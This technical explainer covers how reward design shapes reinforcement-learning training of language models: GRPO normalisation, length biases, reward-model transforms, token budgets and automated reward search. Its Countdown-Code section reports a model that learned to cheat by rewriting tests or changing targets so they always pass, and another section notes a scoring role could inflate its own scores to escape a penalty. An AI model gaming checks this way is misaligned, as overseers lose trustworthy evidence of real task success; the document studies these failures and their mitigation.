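If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

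### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y. Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over the model's own answers. Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that makes answer y more likely. Now subtract a baseline b from every reward. If b does not depend on y, the extra term averages out to

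E[b∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b∇1 = 0

The second step holds because ∇log π = ∇π / π. The last holds because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. The baseline can therefore be any number, and can differ between prompts, without changing the average update.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the noise in policy-gradient updates. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), and the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of the right answer. At even odds, ∇log π is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the update is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 for the right answer and (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the wrong one, so every sample gives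 the correct average.

The mean reward is not always the best baseline. If the model already gives the right answer 80% of the time, a baseline of 0.2 removes the noise, while the mean of 0.8 makes the updates noisier than using no baseline. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) expect the best baseline for language models to often be above the mean, because long answers have larger gradients and tend to receive higher rewards. The best baseline also differs from prompt to prompt.

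GRPO's mean includes the reward of the answer being judged, which seems to break the rule, but Han and Hu show that this hardly matters. Subtracting the mean of the whole group gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers, which obeys the rule. In the group with one right answer, the right answer is 0.75 above the group's mean and 1 above the mean of the other three. The factor of 3/4 is the same for every answer, so it acts like a slightly lower learning rate.

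Centring also helps outside language models. *Reward Centering* (2024) finds that subtracting a running average of the reward helps standard algorithms learn better in tasks that never end and tolerate a constant offset in the reward.

### Dividing by the spread

The proof covers only subtraction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both of GRPO's divisions change what the model learns.

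If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, its rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Dividing the rewards by it therefore gives very hard and very easy questions about five times the weight of a question the model gets right half the time. In a small group, most samples of a very hard question contain no right answer and provide no training signal, so the extra weight takes effect only occasionally. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions would not add this weight, since it scales all the questions alike.

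With large groups, we can work out what the model is now maximising. The gradient for one question is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO is then raising the sum of that quantity over all questions, while the designer wanted the sum of p. The two can disagree about which model is better:

| Model | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 | Sum of p | Sum of 2 arcsin √p |
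|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 3.24 |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 3.34 |

Model X answers more questions correctly, but model Y scores higher under the normalised objective. This trade-off doesn't arise if a model can learn to answer every question correctly.

### Dividing by length

The division by answer length works differently on right and wrong answers. Take an advantage of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

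| | Change per token, 100-token answer | Change per token, 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0100 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces right answers and discourages wrong ones more strongly when they are short, as if the reward were the advantage divided by the answer's length. The baseline b no longer cancels, because b divided by the length depends on the answer. With b = 0.5 and no division by the spread, a wrong answer earns −0.005 if it has 100 tokens and −0.00125 if it has 400, so the model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer.

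Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It keeps the subtraction and divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed. Another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally whichever answer it belongs to, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in PPO code. All five open-source versions they checked divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

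"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using competition maths questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but their growth slowed under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five test sets were also substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 maths competition after 27 hours on eight GPUs. This shows that the simpler method can train a strong model, but it is not a comparison with GRPO.

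DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote increasingly long answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth may come from the division by answer length.

Other measurements show an effect in the same direction, but it seems modest. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model trained with GRPO against an early reference model on 100 school maths questions. Wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. Wrong answers were much longer to begin with, probably because models write more on harder questions, so a gap in length alone doesn't prove a bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's normaliser. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025),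 training on both right and wrong answers with a simpler method produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, which fits the explanation better.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other within a step. It says the effect is stronger in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that treats each answer as a unit and discards many more tokens when an update would be too large.

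### When two copies of the model disagree

The baseline proof also assumes that the answers come from the model being trained. In practice, a fast copy of the model (the sampler) writes the answers and another copy (the trainer) computes the updates. The sampler may store its numbers less precisely than the trainer or be a few updates behind it.

Suppose the trainer gives the right and wrong answers from the earlier example a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler gives the right one 0.6. If both answers earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn and the average update should be 0. Instead it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which moves the trainer towards whichever answer the sampler produces more often.

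Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this drift. The drift in a single step is small, but the program then copies the trainer's parameters back to the sampler, which adds its error again, and over many steps training can collapse. Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because this makes the advantages sum to zero over complete answers, while drift arises at each token. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

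The correction subtracts the average of ∇log π under the sampler (0.1 in the example) from each token's ∇log π. It is called "score centring" because statisticians call ∇log π the score. The sampler's 128 most likely next tokens are enough to approximate the average closely, and runs with the correction took within 1% of the usual time.

Marek and Ryabinin tested score centring by storing the sampler's numbers with fewer and fewer bits while training a 30-billion-parameter model on maths. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy. With the harshest rounding, score centring reached 30%, and truncated importance sampling, the best alternative, reached 12%. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies of the model, and caps that ratio. When the sampler was badly out of date, combining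 the two methods worked best. The researchers deliberately made these mismatches severe to stand in for long training with mild ones, so the size of the benefit in ordinary use is uncertain.

With uncapped ratios, the baseline proof holds exactly again. In the example, the ratios are 0.5/0.6 and 0.5/0.4, and the average update returns to 0. If the program caps ratios at 1.2, the average update is 0.01. Han and Hu find that subtracting the group's mean is enough, even with a cap, if the program uses one ratio for each whole answer. If it uses a separate capped ratio for each token, subtracting the mean generally leaves a bias, so the program also needs score centring.

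### A weight that cancels

A designer who wants shorter answers might subtract a penalty of w for each token. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, so that the penalty is the only thing that separates them. Their rewards are −100w, −200w, −300w and −400w. The mean is −250w and the standard deviation is 111.8w, so the advantages are

150w/111.8w, 50w/111.8w, −50w/111.8w and −150w/111.8w

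or +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive w. The program shortens these wrong answers with the same force whether the penalty is 1 per token or a millionth. At w = 0 the force disappears, because all four rewards are then equal. A designer who finds the penalty too strong and divides it by ten will see no difference in this group. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small w would eventually have less effect.)

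The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because it then sets an exchange rate between correctness and length. Here are the advantages when the 400-token answer is right and earns an extra 1:

| w | Right, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +1.73 | −0.55 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| 0.001 | +1.70 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −0.85 |
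| 0.01 | −0.90 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

Above w = 1/300, the shortest wrong answer outranks the right one. Tuning w can prevent that, but no positive w prevents the full-strength push in groups where every answer is wrong, which may be most groups if the questions are hard for the model. The same push occurs in groups where every answer is right.

Removing the division by the standard deviation solves the problem. The four wrong answers then have advantages of 150w, 50w, −50w and −150w, so a small penalty has a small effect. Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel any weight whose term is the only one that differs within a group.

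### Tripling the weight on syntax

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found a more puzzling effect of a reward weight. They trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 rules, such as having exactly one start event), readability (15 measures that mostly favour simple diagrams) and fidelity (7 measures of similarity to a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the diagram was invalid.

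The experiments used GSPO with four diagrams per prompt and tested each model on 105 new descriptions. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first been trained on example diagrams. The scores are averages over the valid diagrams.

| Weights (syntax : readability : fidelity) | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
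| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 1 : 1 : 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Tripling the weight on syntax lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, well below the model's starting score. Tripling the weight on either of the other two scores also lowered that score, although fidelity barely changed when the extra weight was on readability. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, tripling the syntax weight did not significantly change the syntax score (0.888 and 0.881).

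Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a heavy weight on one score makes the comparison within each group depend mostly on that score. A model that has already learned from examples may produce four diagrams with nearly the same syntax, which leaves mostly noise to learn from. The second is that all three scores describe the same diagram, so optimising one can disrupt the structure that the others depend on.

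The first possible explanation is normalisation, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns slight differences into large advantages. The study did not test this explanation. Every run, including the successful one with equal weights, subtracted the group's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so normalisation alone cannot explain the difference. A run with the 3 : 1 : 1 weights and no division would help to show whether normalisation contributed.

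The return-comparison test gives clearer evidence about the reward. Under the 3 : 1 : 1 reward, counting −1 for each invalid diagram, the model trained with equal weights would average about 0.81 on the test descriptions, while the model trained on the 3 : 1 : 1 reward averages about 0.32. The reward therefore favoured the good diagrams by a wide margin, but the learner failed to find them.

Chance may also have played a large part. The study trained one model per setting, and its significance tests measure variation between test descriptions, not between training runs. It included two separately programmed versions of the equal-weight reward that should be identical, but they gave syntax scores of 0.926 and 0.869. When Llama had not first learned from examples, they gave 0.664 and 0.839, so a model can end up near 0.66 with equal weights too. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights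 as a default and acknowledge that a smaller imbalance than 3:1:1 might have worked.

They also tried replacing the −1 for invalid diagrams with 0. Llama barely changed, but Qwen began drawing almost the same small diagram for every description, with a syntax score of 0.750 and a readability score of 0.964. Rombach and colleagues blame the design of the reward. Yet the more varied diagrams Qwen drew in the run with the penalty would have averaged 0.76 under the penalty-free reward, compared with 0.75 for the near-identical ones. The margin is narrow, but it again suggests that the problem lay with the learner.

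### Reward models and reference answers

For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer y to answer y′ is

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt is one way to make zero meaningful.

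Subtracting the reference score has no effect by itself. The score is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the baseline proof applies, and in GRPO it cancels out when the group's mean is subtracted. The subtraction matters when a nonlinear step follows, because the reference score then determines where each answer falls on the curve.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses log σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, where r_ref is the reference score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes Preference As Reward, which leaves out the logarithm. The reward is then σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference.

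| Score above the reference | σ (Preference As Reward) | log σ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 |

Both curves level off at high scores. Once an answer beats the reference by 4 points, raising its score further adds almost nothing to the reward, which weakens the incentive to exploit mistakes in the reward model. The curves differ at low scores, where improving an answer from −4 to −2 raises the reward by 1.89 with the logarithm and 0.10 without it. The logarithm therefore concentrates training on the worst answers.

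Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless and reported substantial improvements over using the raw scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues reported a win rate at least 5 percentage points higher than competing methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Their method needed only one reference answer per prompt and remained robust to exploitation throughout two full passes through the training data.

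GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo some of this flattening. For example, if four answers beat the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, the sigmoid gives them nearly equal rewards, between 0.982 and 0.999. After the division, their advantages are −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91, so training again pushes the model toward higher scores at full strength. A designer who wants the curve to limit that push should leave out the division.

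### Two scores that no weights can balance

A saturating curve also changes how several scores combine. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, and three answers differ from the reference by these amounts:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum of log σ | Product of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 4 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.44 | 0.64 |
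| C | −3 | 5 | 2 | −3.06 | 0.05 |

The designer wants B, the only answer that beats the reference on both. With weights w₁ and w₂, B beats A only if 2w₁ + w₂ > 6w₁ − 2w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > (4/3)w₁. B beats C only if 2w₁ + w₂ > −3w₁ + 5w₂, which simplifies to w₂ < (5/4)w₁. No nonnegative weights satisfy both conditions, and the designer could find this out with the weight-feasibility test, without any training.

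The sum of log-sigmoids ranks B first with equal weights. A's large lead in helpfulness adds almost nothing to the sum beyond the first few points, while its shortfall in harmlessness lowers the sum by nearly the full amount. Because the sum equals the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, it measures how likely an answer is to beat the reference on both qualities, if the two judgements are independent.

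The result depends on the reference answer, because the new form behaves almost like the plain sum when the reference scores far above the model's answers. If the reference scored 10 points higher on both qualities, all three answers would fall on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. Their totals would be −16.02, −17.00 and −18.01, and A would win, as it does in the plain sum.

### Products and gates

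A designer can also use the product of the probabilities. It ranks the three answers in the same order but gives less guidance when one factor is close to zero. If an answer has a 0.001 chance of passing on harmlessness, raising its helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.0004 to the product, compared with 0.59 to the sum of logarithms.

A gate, such as the one in Rombach and colleagues' reward, is stricter still. Their three quality scores count only if the diagram is valid. A gate suits a requirement that a program can check and the model already meets fairly often. If the model almost never meets it, most answers get the same reward and the model has little to learn from.

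### What saturation discards

Levelling off the reward is useful when very high scores are suspect, but some high scores reflect real quality. Raising an answer from 4 points above the reference to 8 on both qualities adds only 0.04 to the sum of log-sigmoids, while the same 4-point improvement from −4 to 0 adds 6.65. The sum also ranks an answer with scores of 3 and 3 above one with scores of 10 and 2, although the second is only 1 point lower on one quality and 7 points higher on the other. If the reward model is right about those 7 points, training loses most of a real improvement.

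Before choosing where the reward curve should level off, a designer can have people compare answers that score moderately well with answers that score very highly. If people can't tell them apart or prefer the moderate scorers, flattening the curve above the moderate scores loses little useful information. If they reliably prefer the high scorers, a better reference answer would make the curve level off at a higher score.

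## Fixed length penalties and token budgets in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Training usually rewards only the final answer and doesn't penalize extra steps, so responses can become very long. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 16,590 tokens per question on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Much of this text is probably unnecessary, because when they sampled several responses to the same question from models in this family, the longest correct response was two to three times as long as the shortest.

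Penalizing the model for every token would discourage waste. But the model needs tokens to work out the answer, and too large a penalty makes it stop reasoning too soon.

### The price of one more token

Let p(L) be the chance that a model answers a question correctly after writing L tokens. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs λ, the expected reward is

p(L) − λL

If each extra token helps less than the one before, the reward is highest at the length where one more token adds λ to the chance of being right, or p′(L) = λ. That length depends on the question. Suppose p(L) = 1 − e^(−L/s), where s is 200 for an easy question and 2,000 for a hard one. The best length is then s × ln(1/(λs)), and the model is right with probability 1 − λs.

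| λ | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 782 tokens, 98% right | 3,219 tokens, 80% right |
| 0.0003 | 563 tokens, 94% right | 1,022 tokens, 40% right |
| 0.0005 | 461 tokens, 90% right | 0 tokens, 0% right |

Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowers the chance of success on the easy question by 8 percentage points and makes the model stop attempting the hard one. Even the first token on the hard question raises the chance of success by only 0.0005, which is no more than the penalty for writing it.

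The right λ also changes as the model learns. Suppose the designer wants answers of about 2,000 tokens to the hard question, which requires λ = 0.00018 at first. Training then improves the model until s falls to 500. If λ stays the same, answers shrink to about 1,190 tokens and the model is right 91% of the time. Keeping answers at 2,000 tokens would raise that to 98%, but the designer would have to lower λ to about 0.00004, a fifth of its original value.

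### A fixed charge throughout training

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual penalised reward as

correctness − α × f(L)

where α is fixed and f typically rescales the length relative to other answers to the same question.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, tested how sensitive training is to a fixed weight. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a free allowance of 1,000 tokens and charged λ for every further 1,000. They compared three fixed values with their own method, which adjusts λ during training. These are averages over four maths benchmarks:

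| Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| λ = 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| λ = 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| λ = 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted during training | 47.1% | 1,643 |

A λ between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better, but the return-comparison test suggests that the problem with λ = 0.05 was in the learning. On the test questions, the model trained with the adjusted penalty was right 5.5 percentage points more often, which adds 0.055 to its average score under the fixed reward. Its answers averaged 115 tokens more, which would subtract about 0.006 if all of those tokens were over the allowance. The average excess would have to be about 1,100 tokens larger to reverse the ranking. The fixed reward therefore almost certainly gives the better model a higher score, but training with that reward did not produce a model that scored as well.

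Chen and colleagues object that a uniform length penalty penalizes essential steps as much as repetition. In their method, one model writes the reasoning, splits it into chunks, and scores each chunk's importance from 1 to 5. The penalty on a chunk with score w is proportional to 5 − w, so the most important chunks receive none. They report answers 11% to 39% shorter, with higher accuracy.

However, all three roles share the same reward, so under this formula the scoring role can raise it by giving every chunk a 5, which removes the length penalty. The reported savings suggest that this did not become the dominant behavior, but anyone using the formula should monitor the scores.

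### A penalty only near the limit

Training programs cut off answers at some maximum length. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on the AI company Mistral's first reasoning models, uses a penalty from DAPO that starts shortly before this cutoff. With a maximum of M tokens and a warning zone of Z tokens, the penalty is

- 0 for answers of up to M − Z tokens
- 0.1 × (L − M + Z)/Z inside the warning zone
- 0.1 for anything longer.

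If the limit M is 16,000 tokens and the penalty zone Z is the last 4,000, an answer of 12,000 tokens has no penalty and one of 14,000 loses 0.05. *Magistral* gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 to a wrong one. A correct answer at the limit still earns 0.9, so the penalty can never make a short wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Inside the zone, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.025, so writing them increases the expected reward if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.8 percentage points.

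This form requires little from the designer because it is meant only to discourage answers from reaching the cutoff. It does little to shorten answers that are already well below the cutoff. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with such a penalty and a maximum of 8,000 tokens. Answers to maths and logic questions became shorter, but the penalty failed on science and engineering questions, where answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens. Lowering the maximum might have helped there, but it would also have increased the pressure to shorten maths answers.

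### A penalty that changes sign

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, reward longer reasoning early in training and penalise it later. Their method, BINGO, classifies tokens as significant or insignificant and always penalises the insignificant ones. For wrong answers, it adds a term that depends on the number of significant tokens, Lˢ:

- k × Lˢ/Lʳ while k ≥ β
- −α × t × Lˢ/Lʳ afterwards.

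Here Lʳ is the number of significant tokens in a reference answer, and k is the slope of a line fitted to the model's recent accuracy. While accuracy is rising, a wrong answer loses less reward the more reasoning it contains. Once k falls below the threshold β, extra reasoning in a wrong answer lowers the reward, and the reduction grows with t, the number of steps since the change. A cap prevents this term from giving a wrong answer a net bonus, so the model gains nothing by padding wrong answers indefinitely.

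The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO and tested each part separately. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths questions, the results were:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 81.4% | 2,771 |
| With the sign-changing term | 79.0% | 2,204 |
| With the penalty on insignificant tokens | 81.4% | 1,734 |
| With both | 82.2% | 894 |

The sign-changing term was weak by itself, so copying only the schedule would probably achieve much less than the full method. BINGO also beat five other length rewards on a score that combines accuracy and brevity. On AIME 2024, it answered 33.3% of questions correctly with 2,943 tokens, compared with 26.7% and 6,961 tokens for a reward for correctness alone. AIME has 30 questions, so the accuracy gain is two questions.

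The schedule responds to accuracy but has no target length. A designer who needs answers to average 2,000 tokens would have to tune α, β, the significance threshold and three other weights.

### An average token budget

Designers used constraints to train language models before they applied them to reasoning length. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues trained a model on several reward models at once. Raising each score improved the answers only up to a point, after which they got worse. The researchers used constraints with learned multipliers to hold the scores near those points, because fixed weights would have kept rewarding the model for passing them. Finding these points still requires a separate measure of quality.

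LACONIC applies a constraint to length. The model should be right as often as possible while its answers average at most B tokens. The algorithm updates the multiplier as it did for the game character's rules, but measures the excess as a fraction of the budget:

λ ← λ + η(average length/B − 1)

With B = 2,000, η = 0.002 and an average of 3,000 tokens, each update adds 0.001 to λ.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, with budgets of 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They compared LACONIC with Efficient-Reasoning, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient; L1-Exact and L1-Max, which use fixed rewards for meeting a target length; and ThinkPrune, which shortens the maximum length in stages. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

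| Method | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | – | – |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | – | – |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

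LACONIC used 25% fewer tokens than Efficient-Reasoning on the first model and 33% fewer on the second, and it was more accurate on both. It used 52% and 71% fewer tokens than the starting models, but some of that reduction came from cutting off training answers at 4,000 tokens, which also shortened answers under plain GRPO. Compared with GRPO, LACONIC used 29% and 40% fewer tokens.

The average token counts in the table are well above the budgets. Answers stayed near the budget during training, but the tests used different questions and allowed up to 32,000 tokens. A model that stays near its budget in training may therefore exceed it in use.

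Tighter token budgets lower accuracy most on hard questions, as expected when each token is penalized. Cutting DeepScaleR's budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on MATH and 6.7 points on the harder AIME. With a budget of 1,000, the larger Qwen3-8B reached 52.2% accuracy using 1,096 tokens, compared with 55.0% using 2,042 tokens with GRPO.

The step size needed little tuning. With a budget of 1,500, DeepScaleR's accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and its average length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens, for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01.

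### Why LACONIC changes the standard method

The standard multiplier method trains the model on correctness − λ(L − B)/B. Under this reward, a 500-token answer scores higher than an equally correct 1,000-token answer even if the budget is 2,000. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the average answer length fell below 10 tokens and training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and nearly matched LACONIC. On DeepScaleR, the standard method ended at an average of 3,281 tokens and LACONIC at 2,119, both with a budget of 1,500.

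They explain that the standard length penalty favours shorter answers whenever its weight, λ, is above 0. Group normalisation probably makes this worse, because it cancels λ in any group where the answers are all right or all wrong.

LACONIC instead charges only for tokens over the budget:

correctness − λ × max(0, (L − B)/B)

Answers within the budget now receive no length penalty, so shortening them further does not increase the reward. The multiplier's update still uses the plain average length.

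The researchers also cap λ. A correct answer whose length L exceeds the budget B receives a reward of 1 − λ(L − B)/B, while a wrong answer within the budget receives 0. If λ exceeds B/(L − B), the wrong answer receives the higher reward. They therefore calculate the cap from the longest answer allowed. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1.

Penalising only the excess can discourage a model from sensibly using more tokens on harder questions, even when its average length meets the budget. For example, a model that writes 500 tokens on easy questions and 3,500 on hard ones meets a budget of 2,000 on average if the two kinds are equally common. It still receives a penalty of 0.75λ on every hard question until λ reaches 0. In an idealised version of the method, this provably lowers accuracy by at most B/M, where M is the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 and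 a maximum of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the loss is small.

### A floor on accuracy

A designer may know what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens it should take. Gao and colleagues turn the problem around with a method called PALU, which looks for the smallest length limit L at which the model still answers a question correctly often enough:

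minimise L subject to accuracy(L) ≥ C

With a multiplier λ on the accuracy requirement, the best token limit is where one more token adds 1/λ to accuracy. This is the same condition as for a fixed per-token penalty, except that the accuracy requirement now determines the penalty. In practice, PALU replaces the multiplier with a rule for each question. It lowers the limit if the model met the requirement last time and resets it to the maximum otherwise.

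The size of each cut depends on how much the correct answers vary in length. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, which meets the requirement of C = 0.8, and their lengths are 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800, 2,000, 2,600 and 3,000 tokens. One version of PALU subtracts the gap between the longest and the median correct answer from the limit. The gap here is 1,200 tokens, so a limit of 3,000 becomes 1,800. Answers over the new limit earn nothing, and GRPO reinforces the shorter ones. If the model doesn't adapt, its success rate falls below 80% and the full limit returns.

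PALU raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut its average output length from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens. The method closest to it in accuracy, the three-stage AutoThink, reached 55.7% with 4,893 tokens. With PALU, accuracy fell on one benchmark, Minerva, from 26.0% to 24.2%.

The comparison does not include GRPO with a constant limit, so some of the improvement may have come from reinforcement learning in general. Although both studies used this model, PALU's results are not directly comparable with LACONIC's because PALU trained with limits of up to 16,000 tokens and LACONIC with 4,000, and the benchmarks differed.

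PALU controls accuracy but not total token use, since any question the model gets right less than 80% of the time keeps the full limit. It also needs correct answers of different lengths. If they were all equally long, cutting the limit by one token could reduce accuracy from 100% to 0. The designer still has to choose the step size. Larger cuts shortened answers faster but slightly reduced accuracy.

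### Where a flat penalty was enough

A fixed penalty can work well when the task never requires the unwanted behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one containing the numbers and the target and the other a test of the solution. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

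The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test, the model cheated on 96% of puzzles. They then repeated the training with a flat penalty p for cheating:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle and passes the test | 1 |
| Passes the test by cheating | 1 − p |
| Fails the test | 0 |

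With p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. Larger penalties worked better. They also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests in one benchmark and from 14% to 3% in another.

Even the smallest penalty worked, perhaps because group normalisation cancels p in any group where every answer either solves the puzzle or cheats.

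None of these penalties removed the incentive to cheat on puzzles the model could not solve, because cheating still earned at least 0.25, while failing earned 0. Setting p to 1 would remove that incentive. Khalifa and colleagues say this setting would require an exact check of every answer, but in their environment a cheating detector would be enough, since a solution that passes an unmodified test is correct.

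The penalty depended on reliable detection, which was easy here because cheating meant editing a file, and a program could compare the files before and after. A cheat that the detector missed would earn the full reward of 1, so training would favour it over the kinds that were caught. The experiment tested only open cheating within a single response, by one model. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better than the penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the highest share in the comparison.

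## Automated reward design that searches form and weights separately

In nearly all the cases so far, a person chose whether to change the reward's weights or its form. Language models can now make that choice too. The model writes a reward function as code, a program trains an agent on it, and the model uses the results to revise the code before the cycle repeats. The program saves every version with its score, so researchers can also measure how much each kind of change contributes.

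Eureka, a 2023 system, set the pattern. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an evolutionary search:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's variables, then writes a batch of reward functions (16 by default).
2. A program trains an agent on each one.
3. The program keeps the reward whose agent did best on the task metric.
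4. The model receives that reward and a log of how each component changed during training, and writes the next batch.

On standard robot tasks, rewards found this way matched or beat those written by experts. But a new version of a reward can change both its components and its weights, so if it scores badly, the cause may be poor components or just one badly chosen weight.

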